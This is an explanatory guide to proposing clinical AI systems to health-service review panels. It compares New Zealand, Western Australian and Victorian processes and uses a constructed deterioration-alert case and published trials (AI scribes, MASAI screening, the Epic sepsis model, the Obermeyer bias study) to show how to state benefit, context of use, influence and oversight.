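# Proposing a clinical or operational AI system to a health service: intended benefit, context of use, influence on decisions and human oversight

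## What an AI proposal is and who decides on it

An AI proposal is a written request for a health service to approve the development, trial or use of an AI system for a stated purpose. The author may be a clinician, a manager, a research team or a supplier working with hospital staff. A review panel (the committee or officers with authority over such requests) then approves, limits or refuses it. New Zealand's public health service has had a national expert group for this work since 2023, and Western Australia's public health system issued a checklist for clinical AI proposals in 2025.

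The panel needs four statements from the applicant. The intended benefit is the measurable improvement over current practice that the applicant promises. The context of use covers the users, patients, setting, inputs, point in the workflow and exclusions for which the applicant seeks approval. The degree of influence is how far the system's output shapes or replaces a decision about a patient or a service. Human oversight means the people, powers, information and time that the health service provides to check, override or stop the system. Accuracy figures cannot replace any of these statements, because the harm from a wrong output depends on who receives it and what they do next.

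### A constructed case

In an invented example, a hospital has 30,000 adult admissions a year. In 1,200 of them, the patient seriously deteriorates, which can lead to intensive care or death. The hospital wants an AI alert that identifies these patients early. The developer claims a per-admission sensitivity of 80% (the share of deteriorating admissions that the alert flags) and specificity of 90% (the share of all other admissions that it does not flag).

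The hospital is considering two versions. In version A, the alert prompts a nurse to review the patient. In version B, the same model also automatically reduces how often nurses check the pulse, breathing and blood pressure of patients it scores as low risk.

Both versions use the same software with the same claimed accuracy, but a mistake has different consequences in each. When the model misses a deteriorating patient in version A, routine observations continue and a nurse may still notice. In version B, the same wrong score removes some of the checks that would have exposed it. Tan (2026), in *Speech by Mr Tan Kiat How, Senior Minister of State*, made this distinction for Singapore's health system, saying that once an AI system can act, those responsible must settle what authority it has, which decisions stay human and whether anyone can stop it quickly. Tan was discussing AI agents, and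 version B is much simpler, but a panel would have to ask its sponsor the same questions.

### Why clearance by a regulator is not enough

A device regulator assesses a product against its intended purpose, which is the use the manufacturer declares (some countries call this "intended use"). A review panel assesses how the product will be used on particular wards with particular staff. If the manufacturer in the constructed case declared the alert as an aid to nurses, clearance would cover version A at most, and the hospital would have no regulator's opinion on cutting observations.

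The health service also has duties that clearance does not fulfil. Under WA Health's *Artificial Intelligence Standard* (2025), staff may use clinical AI only if its developers trained it on suitable data representative of the Western Australian population. The local health service must test the system with de-identified or synthetic local data before implementing it, and must pilot it if the remaining risk is moderate or higher.

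Some systems never go through a regulator. Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) regulates software that a manufacturer intends for purposes such as diagnosis, monitoring, prediction or treatment, which excludes a good deal of hospital software. Governments can also exempt products that would otherwise be regulated. In Singapore, an order that took effect on 13 February 2026 exempted AI devices built by selected public healthcare bodies, for use in public healthcare, from product registration and manufacturer's licensing, subject to safeguards, according to Rahmat Lim's *HSA introduces exemption from manufacturer’s licensing and product registration requirements for AI-SaMD* (2026). New Zealand had not yet introduced a risk-based scheme for regulating software and AI in May 2026, when the trade news site eHealthNews.nz (2026) reported that a Medical Products Bill would do so.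 Where no regulator has reviewed a system, the review panel may be the first body independent of the developer to do so.

### What the other approvals decide

Applicants usually submit an AI proposal alongside several other applications, and they easily mistake one body's approval for approval from all of them.

Device regulation determines whether a supplier may lawfully market the product for its declared purpose. Research ethics approval determines whether a study treats its participants acceptably, including how researchers obtain consent. A privacy assessment covers whether the service may collect, use and disclose patient information in the way the system requires, and where that information will go. Procurement determines which supplier the service will pay and on what terms. Those terms can matter a great deal for AI. For example, WA Health requires contracts that oblige vendors to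 declare any AI in a product, give notice when they release a new AI feature and let the customer opt out of such features. The review panel decides whether the tool is worth using on a particular ward in a particular way, which none of these other processes covers.

The same system can need different approvals at different times. The alert in the constructed example might go to a research governance office while the hospital studies its accuracy. Before nurses start acting on it, it might go to clinical governance, the health service's own processes for safety and quality of care.

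New Zealand divides the work further. Health New Zealand, the national public health service, has a National Artificial Intelligence and Algorithm Expert Advisory Group that reviews proposals. Its terms of reference, set out in *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithm Expert Advisory Group*, authorise it to endorse a use of AI. The group then sends its written endorsement, with its risk assessment and any recommended mitigations, to the body that makes the decision. Depending on the case, that body may be responsible for data governance, funding, clinical governance, health technology assessment or research ethics.

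AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, show how far apart these steps can be. *Two AI medical scribes endorsed by Health NZ* (McBeth, 2025) reported that Heidi Health and iMedX had been endorsed through a process of separate privacy, security and expert group reviews. Yet Health New Zealand's staff guidance, *Generative AI and Large Language Models*, lists iMedX and two other suppliers as endorsed "subject to completion of all privacy, security and contractual processes". Only Heidi's enterprise version is listed without that condition. Health New Zealand returned to the question of purchasing in April 2026, when it asked for bids to join a national panel of scribe suppliers. By then, 1,250 clinicians were already using Heidi (McBeth, 2026, *National panel for AI scribe suppliers to be established*).

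One of the parallel reviews can leave a basic question open even when a tool is widely used. In April 2026 a member of the public quoted an assessment entry recording that the vendor had not made clear where Heidi's model was hosted. Health New Zealand (2026) replied the following month that the model was hosted in Sydney and that Heidi had committed to moving it to New Zealand once the infrastructure there is available.

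### Developers, deployers and kinds of use

The developer builds or maintains an AI system, and the deployer is the health service that puts it into use. In the constructed case, the hospital is the deployer and remains responsible for how its nurses use the alert, whatever the developer promised. Singapore's Ministry of Health used a similar division in its 2026 guidelines for AI in healthcare (AIHGle 2.0). Tan summarised them as requiring developers to develop responsibly, institutions to deploy safely and health professionals to use AI wisely. A hospital that writes its own algorithm is both developer and deployer, so its panel has to judge colleagues' work.

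Proposals also differ by type of use. Clinical use supports clinical decisions. Clinical-operational use is part of a clinical workflow but does not directly affect those decisions. Operational use is for general administration. *HealthX delivering five AI and innovation initiatives* (McBeth, 2026) describes initiatives that include an example of each, from Health New Zealand's programme for rolling out AI and other innovations. AI-enabled assessment of skin lesions is clinical, a scribe that drafts notes is clinical-operational, and the Copilot assistant for leadership and digital services is operational.

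These labels depend on how a product is used. A scribe that began to suggest diagnoses would become clinical, even if its name and supplier stayed the same. Applicants have some incentive to choose the milder label, since it may bring less scrutiny. Both versions of the constructed alert are clinical, because how often nurses observe a patient is a decision about that patient's care, but the sponsor of version B might make it sound operational by describing it as a way to save nursing hours.

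### Health New Zealand's proposal form

Health New Zealand's *AI Proposal* is the form that applicants complete for the national expert group. The group first considers whether AI is appropriate for the problem. If the members decide it is, they go on to consider eight areas: consumer, Māori, equity, ethics, clinical, data, technical and legal.

The opening box follows this order. Applicants must describe the problem, its scale, the inequities in it, the number of people affected, the impact for Māori and how the service manages the problem now. They then explain why AI is appropriate, describe the settings where staff will use it and name the "specific, measurable outcomes" that would indicate success. For the constructed alert, the sponsor would have to start with how nurses currently detect deterioration and where that fails. The sponsor would report the 80% sensitivity later, in the box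 on testing and validation, where Health New Zealand also asks whether the system needs further validation on the service's own data.

The box about use in practice contains one question on oversight, "Is human oversight intended?", alongside questions on workflow, training and barriers to use. The next question is about where accountability will lie. A sponsor could truthfully answer yes for version A, where a nurse reviews each flagged patient. The sponsor could also answer yes for version B if a senior nurse looked once a week at a list of patients whose observations the system had reduced, though this would be too late for most of them. To tell the two arrangements apart, the panel needs to know who will check, when, and with what power to reverse the result. The applicant has to volunteer these details or wait for the panel to ask.

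The form grew out of local work at Waitematā, a health district of about 650,000 people in Auckland. Staff there found that international guidance did not fit their needs, particularly on Māori rights over data and the guardianship of patients' information. In 2023 they published their own framework of one overarching question and eight domains. They put appropriateness first because it makes applicants define the problem properly and shows early whether the data are good enough to support an AI system. According to Health New Zealand's *AI use in Waitematā*, the district's governance group includes consumer representatives as well as experts in fields such as ethics, Māori health, privacy and law. The group tried the framework on real proposals, including a tool that looks for early signs of diabetic eye disease in retinal images. After that first round, it added questions about clinicians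 with a commercial stake in the product, continued monitoring and what happens if the developer's ownership changes.

The national group was in place by March 2023, when the health minister spoke about it at a conference (McBeth, 2023, *AI and Algorithm Expert Advisory Group for health*). New Zealand had by then merged its 20 district health boards into one organisation. In *My View*, Whittaker (2025), the group's chair, traces the national checklist to the district framework and counts nine perspectives by including appropriateness. The group reviews a proposal twice, at the concept stage and before final endorsement.

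The organisation around the group changed in 2026, but Health New Zealand confirmed in May that the group still guides and endorses AI projects. It listed the group beside two other bodies, HealthX and a Centre for Digital Modernisation of Health. HealthX has its own pipeline for problems and solutions that people in the sector submit. *HealthX building a governed AI Foundation Service* (McBeth, September 2026) reports that HealthX also has a national Clinical Innovation Advisory Group and requires a clinical champion for every initiative. The two routes share at least one person, since eHealthNews.nz announced in May that Whittaker would become HealthX's clinical director and lead its advisory group. A third route may follow for AI that counts as a medical device. Pharmac, which manages public funding of medicines, announced in *Improving the assessment of medical devices* (2026) that it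 and Health New Zealand were developing a national entry point for device assessments and would trial a new application process.

The proposal form has no version number or date of issue. Health New Zealand still requires applicants to register with the expert group every plan to develop or implement AI, and every proposal needs the support of a staff member. Several routes are now open, so a sponsor would benefit from asking the group which one applies before filling anything in.

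### Western Australia's checklist

Western Australia's Clinical AI Proposal checklist is an appendix to its AI standard. The current version, 1.1, dates from 12 February 2026 and differs from the original only in the name of an oversight committee. Most of the checklist's seven questions refer the applicant to another body or document.

The applicant first confirms that the proposal falls within the state's AI policy, and second that the product either has TGA approval or is not regulated by the TGA. The third question is whether the tool is for production or research. Production tools go to clinical or health technology governance, and research tools go to research governance. Fourth, a tool that uses official or personal information needs approval from information governance. The fifth question covers effects on Aboriginal people, people from culturally and linguistically diverse backgrounds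 and people in poorer circumstances, and refers to two equity policies. The last two questions cover the steps after approval, when the applicant adds the proposal to the local queue for digital projects and, in some cases, the state's AI Advisory Board also reviews it.

None of the seven questions covers the benefit the applicant expects or how people will oversee the system. That information has to come from the documents that go to the governance body under the third question, which include a completed state AI assurance self-assessment, a cloud service assessment, a patient safety risk assessment and a plan for following national guidance on the clinical use of AI. The main text of the standard partly fills the gap by requiring health services to document a system's purpose, benefits and limitations.

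| Statement | Health New Zealand's form | Western Australia's checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Intended benefit | Direct questions on the problem, current management and measurable outcomes | No question; left to the attachments |
| Context of use | Direct questions on settings and workflow, none on exclusions | Production or research only; the rest left to the attachments |
| Degree of influence | Indirect, through workflow and the impact on clinicians | No question; the patient safety assessment should cover over-reliance |
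| Human oversight | Direct but brief: whether the applicant intends it, and where accountability lies | No question; left to the attachments |

The two documents have different purposes, so the blanks in the right-hand column are not necessarily a fault. WA Health uses its checklist to make sure that a proposal reaches every body with a say in it, while Health New Zealand covers this with a single box on other approvals. Both documents are weak on how much the system influences decisions. The sponsors of versions A and B could give the same answers to all seven questions on the Western Australian checklist. The New Zealand form would show the difference only if the sponsor described the workflow in enough detail to mention that low scores lead to fewer observations. Version B might well breach the Western Australian standard, which reserves final clinical decisions for a clinician, but a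 panel that read only the checklist could not detect this.

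## Stating the problem and the intended benefit

A statement of intended benefit is useful to a panel only if later results could prove it wrong. No result could disprove "The alert will improve patient safety", because the sponsor has not said what will improve, from what level or by when. A testable version would be "Within a year, nurses will review 75% of deteriorating patients in time to act, up from 58% now". If the figure is 60% a year later, the hospital will know that the prediction was wrong. An applicant who has only the developer's accuracy figures cannot write this version, because most of the information it needs is about how the service runs today.

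### Victoria's five questions

*Governance Models for AI Solutions in Victorian Public Health Services* (Victorian Department of Health, 2026) sets out five questions for health service staff to answer, in order, about a proposed AI system before they begin a full assessment. A "no" to any of the first four stops the proposal, at least for now, and a "no" to the fifth pauses it.

The health service first asks whether there is a clearly defined problem or decision for the system to address. The problem should be concrete and observable, a particular business or clinical area should own it, and it should still need solving if the AI system did not exist. The last condition rules out proposals that start from a product. In the constructed case, suppose the warning score that nurses already calculate from routine observations misses 500 deteriorating patients a year. That problem meets the condition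 because it would need solving even without the AI system. "We are not using our data to predict deterioration" does not meet it, because this would not be a problem if the product did not exist.

The sponsor must then state a benefit that is specific, measurable and plausible. The department also wants the benefit to appear within a reasonable time, such as during a pilot or early implementation. A sponsor who expects results only after the hospital has rebuilt its records system could not take the proposal further.

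The third question is about money. The sponsor needs either robust evidence that the system will save money within a reasonable period or, if no savings are expected, clearly defined and measurable benefits that justify the spending. Version A of the constructed alert creates extra work for nurses, so its sponsor could justify the spending only by its benefits. The sponsor of version B would probably claim savings from fewer observations, and would then need robust evidence of them.

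Under the fourth question, the service checks that it has, or plans to have, the necessary data, systems and workforce, and that the project fits its priorities. Under the fifth, a named executive or clinical owner must be accountable, and there must be a realistic intention to change workflows, policies or behaviour. A proposal without an owner waits until it has one. A proposal that passes all five questions goes on to a separate set about risk.

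These questions set a fairly low bar, which is reasonable for a first filter. A sponsor could pass all five without reporting how well the service performs now or who might be worse off. The department covers both points elsewhere in the same guidance, which a panel using only the five questions would miss. The department expects measurable benefits over existing alternatives, metrics chosen before implementation, and an evaluation that considers diverse populations, including Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people where relevant.

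### Why accuracy is not benefit

If the developer's figures hold, the hypothetical alert flags 960 (80%) of the 1,200 admissions in which the patient deteriorates and misses the other 240. It also wrongly flags 2,880 (10%) of the remaining 28,800 admissions. The hospital therefore gets 3,840 alerts a year, about 10.5 a day, and one in four is correct.

Overall accuracy, the share of all admissions that a system classifies correctly, is even less informative here. The alert correctly classifies 26,880 of the 30,000 admissions, or 89.6%. A system that never raised an alert would help nobody, but it would correctly classify 28,800, or 96%.

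The hospital already finds some of the 960 patients, so they cannot all be counted as the benefit either. Suppose the existing score identifies 700 of the 1,200 deteriorating patients, and 650 of those 700 are among the 960 that the alert identifies.

| Deteriorating patients a year (constructed) | Alert flags | Alert misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing score finds | 650 | 50 | 700 |
| Existing score misses | 310 | 190 | 500 |
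| Total | 960 | 240 | 1,200 |

If the hospital runs the alert alongside the score, it finds 310 more patients. Nurses would answer about 12 alerts for each additional patient found (3,840 divided by 310), compared with four per patient based on the developer's figures. If the hospital replaces the score with the alert, it misses the 50 patients whom only the score finds, and the net gain drops to 260. The sponsor therefore has to say which the hospital intends.

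Even this comparison is incomplete. It should also count the existing score's false alarms. The alert might flag some of the 650 shared patients hours before the score does, a real benefit that the table does not show. But experienced nurses often worry about a patient before any score changes, so some of the 310 may already be getting attention. The baseline should describe what staff actually do, including their informal practices, and the sponsor would need to audit patient records to find out.

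Finding a patient also has to change what happens to them. Suppose, again with invented figures, that nurses' reviews change the treatment of half of the 310 patients, and that the new treatment prevents serious deterioration in one in five of those. Then 31 patients a year avoid it. This would be well worth having, but the hospital could neither confirm nor refute it from one year's totals, because a count of around 1,200 events varies by about 35 from year to year through chance alone (roughly the square root of the count). A sponsor would do better to promise more timely reviews in the first year than fewer deteriorations, and to leave deaths and intensive care admissions to a longer study across several hospitals.

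### A benefit statement for version A

With these figures, the sponsor of version A could write the following.

| Part | Constructed statement |
|---|---|
| Problem | The warning score misses 500 of the 1,200 patients who deteriorate each year |
| Owner | The director of nursing |
| Baseline | 58% of deteriorating patients (700) get a timely review, if nurses follow up everyone the score flags; an audit of records will check this |
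| Comparator | The existing score alone, on wards that start using the alert later |
| Outcome measure | Share of deteriorating patients whom a nurse reviews in time to act |
| Size and date | At least 75% (900 patients) twelve months after the start; below 65%, the hospital withdraws the alert |
| Who gains | Patients whom the score alone would have missed |
| Who might lose | Patients who wait while a nurse answers a false alarm; any group in which the model misses more people |
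| Full cost | Licence, integration, local testing, training, maintenance, monitoring, and nurses' time for about 3,840 reviews a year |

The target is lower than the 1,010 patients, or 84%, that the score and the alert could find together. That result depends on the developer's accuracy figures holding at this hospital, which they may not, and on nurses answering every alert promptly. The 65% threshold matters as much as the target because it commits the hospital to a decision before anyone becomes attached to the product.

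Sponsors can easily leave staff time out of the cost because no supplier bills for it. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a systematic review, includes a study in which a sepsis alert increased clinicians' workload, although the review rates the evidence on such tools as very low in certainty.

### What the scribe trials measured

Suppliers and hospitals usually promote AI scribes as a way to save doctors' time and reduce burnout. Researchers have tested both claims in randomised trials, and the results depended considerably on the comparator and the outcome measure.

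Some of the early evidence had no comparison group. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* followed 263 clinicians in six US health systems and found that the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. Without a group that carried on as before, nobody can tell how much of this large drop came from the scribe rather than the season, the novelty or other changes at work.

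In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to one of three groups for two months. Two groups used an AI scribe, either Microsoft's DAX Copilot or Nabla, and the control group wrote notes as usual. The main outcome was time spent writing each note, measured from computer logs. Compared with the control group, Nabla users cut this time by 9.5% (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). The change for DAX users was 1.7%, which could easily have been chance.

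The saving was small in absolute terms. HealthDay reported that Nabla users saved an estimated 41 seconds, but doctors in the control group also became 18 seconds faster, so only about 23 seconds were due to the scribe. A hospital that compared only Nabla users before and after would have attributed all 41 seconds to the scribe. The physicians also used the scribes in only about a third of visits, so a sponsor who multiplied the saving per use by the total number of appointments would overstate the benefit.

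Burnout, task load and exhaustion scores improved with both products. Physicians using DAX reported a task load about 40 points lower than the control group did on a 400-point scale. These were secondary outcomes, and Lukac and colleagues wanted larger trials to confirm them. DAX users seem to have felt better even though they did not write notes measurably faster. This suggests that a sponsor should treat time and well-being as separate benefits and measure each one.

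*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes a University of Wisconsin trial with well-being as its main outcome. Researchers randomly assigned 66 practitioners to receive an AI scribe in one of three waves, and those still waiting served as the comparison group. The constructed hospital could likewise introduce its alert ward by ward, in random order, which would give every ward the tool eventually and still provide a fair comparison.

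In a multistate trial of ambient AI scribes, the share of Wisconsin practitioners with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%. The share with high professional fulfilment rose from 25.8% to 41.5%, but Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that the overall gain in fulfilment was modest and not statistically significant. A sponsor could therefore cite the trial to support a promise of less exhaustion, but not of more satisfying work. Documentation time fell by about 22 minutes (0.36 hours) a day.

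Proposals also often promise less work outside working hours, but the Wisconsin result for this outcome was sensitive to extreme values. Afshar and Baumann traced some of these values to the way they had converted computer logs into a standard eight-hour day. After they removed the top 3% of observations, the reduction was 0.19 hours, with a confidence interval that reached zero. The reduction in time spent on notes remained after a similar check. Sponsors who plan to use computer logs as their outcome measure should decide how to treat extreme values before they see the results.

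A proposal should state time savings from measurements, because asking staff whether they save time is a poor substitute. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) cites a study of 252 physicians in which 86.5% believed that their documentation time had fallen, but these beliefs had no overall association with the measured change. Staff opinion is still a good measure of whether staff like a tool, and their satisfaction may be worth paying for.

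Time saved on notes does not automatically become extra appointments. In Singapore, trained observers timed nine clinicians through 169 consultations, with and without an AI scribe (Tan and Heng, 2026, *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*). Documentation time fell from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per consultation with the scribe, but total time per patient did not change significantly. Clinicians looked at the patient for 77.1% of the consultation with the scribe, compared with 69.6% without it. These results would have disappointed a clinic that bought the scribe to shorten its waiting list, though they might have pleased one that wanted better consultations.

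Larger studies and pooled analyses have not settled how much time scribes save. *Beyond Time Saved* cites a moderate pooled reduction in documentation workload of 0.71 standard deviations across 14 studies, but the studies were generally low in quality and their results varied widely. In *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, the pooled figure for documentation time is 0.24, with a confidence interval ranging from a large saving to a moderate increase. Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group, took part in a comparison of more than 1,800 scribe users with 6,770 other clinicians. Rebecca Mishuris, the group's chief health information officer, said the modest time savings were unlikely to explain the whole change in burnout.

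The financial case also depends on the comparator, because some clinics already employ people to write notes. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* cites a programme of human scribes in two emergency departments that cut documentation time by 36%, so an AI scribe might save doctors in such a department no time, but it could still save money. At Wisconsin, according to Afshar and Baumann, the number of practitioners using virtual scribes fell from 250 to 35 as the AI tool spread, and the cost of virtual scribes fell by $4.4 million. Finance staff can find that saving in the accounts, but a saving of 23 seconds per note would not appear there unless the clinic used the time for something it would otherwise have paid for.

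### Why a workload claim needs a safety measure

A proposal that promises to reduce work needs to measure more than the time saved. It also needs a measure that would get worse if staff were skipping something important. For example, a doctor who signs an AI scribe's drafts without reading them will save more time than one who checks every line, so a hospital that measures only time would wrongly favour the first.

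For scribes, the natural choice is errors in the final notes, though there is less evidence on errors than on time. Physicians in the UCLA trial reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", and there was one mild adverse event. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey that included 141 UK general practitioners who used scribes, 44% said they found errors in 10–30% of the documentation. About half of the users considered the errors insignificant or minor. These reports cover only errors that doctors noticed, so they don't measure how many went unnoticed.

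Independent checking gives a more direct measure. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes work by Asgari and colleagues, in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences in AI-written notes. They judged 1.47% to be hallucinations (statements with no basis in the original consultation) and classed 44% of those as serious enough to affect diagnosis or management. They also recorded an omission rate of 3.45%. If hallucinations occurred at random, about a quarter of 20-sentence notes would contain at least one. In practice they probably cluster, so fewer notes would be affected, but those notes would contain more errors on average.

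Researchers at Wisconsin scored 7,966 notes and reported a mean accuracy of 4.44, apparently on a five-point scale. This average is reassuring about typical notes but gives little information about rare, dangerous ones. A sponsor who promises that a scribe will save time would do better to have clinicians check a random sample of signed notes against recordings, where patients have agreed, and report the number of serious errors.

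### Workload and missed cancers in the MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening is the best example to follow for pairing the two measures. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results for 105,934 women randomly assigned to screening with or without AI. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard in Europe. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist then read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones, with the software marking suspicious areas.

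The system was meant to save radiologists' time, and earlier results from the trial had shown a 44% reduction in screen-reading workload. The danger was that a single reader would miss cancers that a second would have caught. The trial's primary outcome was therefore interval cancers, which screening does not detect and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. This is a demanding test because it relies on diagnoses made outside the system, so it includes diagnosed cancers that both the software and the radiologist missed.

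Before looking at the results, the researchers also had to decide how much higher an interval cancer rate they would accept with AI. They set a non-inferiority margin of 20%, meaning that the AI group would pass if the data ruled out a rate more than 20% above the control group's. The rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). AI-supported screening passed because the upper end of the interval was just below 1.20.

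ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports the same result as a 12% reduction in interval cancers. There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, but the trial did not establish a reduction, because the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. A hospital could fairly cite MASAI for a large saving in reading time without a substantial rise in missed cancers, but it should not promise fewer missed cancers on this evidence.

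Screening with AI detected 338 cancers, compared with 262 in the control group. Sensitivity was higher with AI (80.5% compared with 73.8%), and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The benefit to patients is less clear, because the 76 extra cancers found at screening came with only 11 fewer interval cancers. Radiologists would probably have found some of the other extra cancers at a later round, and some might never have caused harm. Follow-up through future rounds should help to distinguish these cases, and Kristina Lång, who led the study, has called for that work and for research on cost-effectiveness. The trial also used one AI system and one type of mammography machine in a single country, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced.

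In Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, Lång says that many Swedish regions have already started to use the method. These regions have an unusually good basis for doing so, because the researchers measured workload and harm in the same women under the same arrangement.

Version B of the constructed alert needs this kind of pairing. Its sponsor would promise fewer hours spent on observations. If the hospital treats every unflagged patient as low risk, those hours will be saved on 26,160 admissions, and 240 of those patients will deteriorate. The existing score catches 50 of the 240, and would probably catch fewer with less frequent observations. A suitable safety measure would be the number of patients on reduced observations who have a cardiac arrest or need emergency transfer to intensive care.

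The sponsor could not simply copy MASAI's 20% margin. In the Swedish trial, that margin allowed at most one additional interval cancer among about 2,800 women. Serious deterioration is far more common in the constructed hospital, at 40 per 1,000 admissions, and a 20% increase would mean 240 more patients a year. The panel should ask how many patients the margin represents and who agreed that this number was acceptable.

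### When the model predicts the wrong thing

A sponsor can choose a sensible benefit and still fail to deliver it because the developer trained the model to predict something else. The best-known case comes from the United States, where health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex needs extra nursing support and easier access to appointments. Places are limited, so many health systems used commercial software to rank patients. The intended benefit was to get help to the people who needed it most.

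Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined a widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital. Its developer had trained it to predict each patient's future healthcare costs. Insurers already hold cost data, and sick people generally use more care, but spending also depends on whether people can get care and whether they trust those who provide it. Black patients' care cost about $1,800 less a year than that of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so the algorithm gave Black patients lower scores.

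The software did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. A panel that checked only the accuracy of its cost predictions would have found nothing wrong. The problem appeared only when the researchers compared the scores with patients' health. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above a cutoff. At that cutoff, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. The researchers estimated that removing this disparity would raise the proportion of automatically identified patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

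The developer confirmed the finding in its own national data on about 3.7 million patients. It then worked with the researchers to try a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%. In October 2019, New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to the developer's parent company, UnitedHealth Group, and told the company to show that the product was not discriminatory or stop using it. In 2021, Obermeyer and colleagues published the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* to help health organisations compare what their algorithms should predict with what they actually predict.

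A 2024 US health department rule required covered healthcare providers and insurers to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use inputs such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The 2019 product did not use race as an input, so a search only for such inputs might have missed it. The Victorian Department of Health addresses the problem more directly in its 2026 guidance by telling health services to check that proxy variables, the measurable stand-ins for what they want to know, suit the intended use.

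A sponsor might well have described the care-management software as operational, since it only allocated places on a programme. But the programme was meant for the sickest patients, and because the software had the wrong target, it gave priority to those whose care cost the most.

The constructed alert could have the same weakness. If its developer had trained it on transfers to intensive care, because hospitals record those reliably, it would have learned which patients staff transferred. The training data would have labelled a patient who deteriorated on the ward while intensive care was full as having stayed well. The claimed 80% sensitivity would then apply to transfers, and the sponsor could not use it to calculate how many deteriorating patients the alert would find.

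## Stating the context of use

A developer measures a model's accuracy on particular patients, in hospitals with their own equipment and ways of recording data, so the results may not hold elsewhere. The panel can use the context-of-use statement to judge whether the developer's evidence applies and to see exactly which uses it would be approving.

### The elements of the statement

Device regulators have worked out most of the list. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, published *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), often called N81, to help manufacturers describe what their software is for. IMDRF does not intend it as a checklist, but an applicant can use it as one with little change.

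The medical purpose is the type of task, such as screening, diagnosis, monitoring, prediction or treatment. The constructed alert's purpose is prediction. The applicant then names the condition and its severity. The alert's condition is deterioration, which clinicians could reasonably define in several ways, so the sponsor has to specify which events count and within how many hours. The patient population may be everyone, or a group defined by age, sex, diagnosis or disability.

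The intended users may be patients, nurses, general practitioners or specialists. IMDRF suggests asking whether the software would allow new people to perform a task. The answer would be yes if a hospital sent the alert to healthcare assistants instead of registered nurses. The environment can be anywhere from a patient's home to an operating theatre, and its remoteness can matter. A rural hospital with no intensive care unit needs earlier warnings than a city hospital because its patients have to travel for intensive care.

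Contraindications are circumstances in which nobody should use the software. For the alert, one might be end-of-life care, where staff expect abnormal observations and have agreed not to escalate treatment. The last element is the software's function, which covers its inputs, its outputs and how both fit into the workflow. N81 also lists the output's timing, role and autonomy as separate features, which affect how far the system influences a decision.

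IMDRF regards two otherwise identical products as distinct devices if their intended contexts of use differ. The same wrong output can do more harm in one context than in another. Versions A and B of the constructed alert are therefore two devices, and evidence for one does not automatically support the other. Version B also changes its own inputs, because once nurses check a low-risk patient less often, the model calculates that patient's next score from older readings.

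### The Epic sepsis model in different hospitals

Epic Systems, a US supplier of hospital record systems, released a model in 2018 to warn staff about sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's health system. They measured the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the probability that a model scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but it was 0.63 at Michigan.

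At the study's threshold, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%). About one in eight of the flagged hospitalisations involved sepsis. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, which is the figure closest to a measure of benefit over existing care.

Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from different definitions of sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated onset to when clinicians intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition was not the clinically meaningful one. A model that predicts when doctors will recognise sepsis does little to help a hospital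 recognise it sooner.

*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) explains how this problem can arise even when all of a model's inputs are available on time. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a lactate test, and the order itself helps the model predict sepsis. The paper cites a study in which the first Epic model had an AUROC of 0.62 on all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. The AUROC fell to 0.47 when researchers excluded predictions made after the first sign that clinicians were planning treatment. If the constructed alert used the frequency of observations as an input, it might likewise be detecting nurses' worry.

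Results for the first model also varied between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports a pooled AUROC of 0.65 and a heterogeneity index of 99.7%, meaning almost all the variation in results reflected real differences rather than chance.

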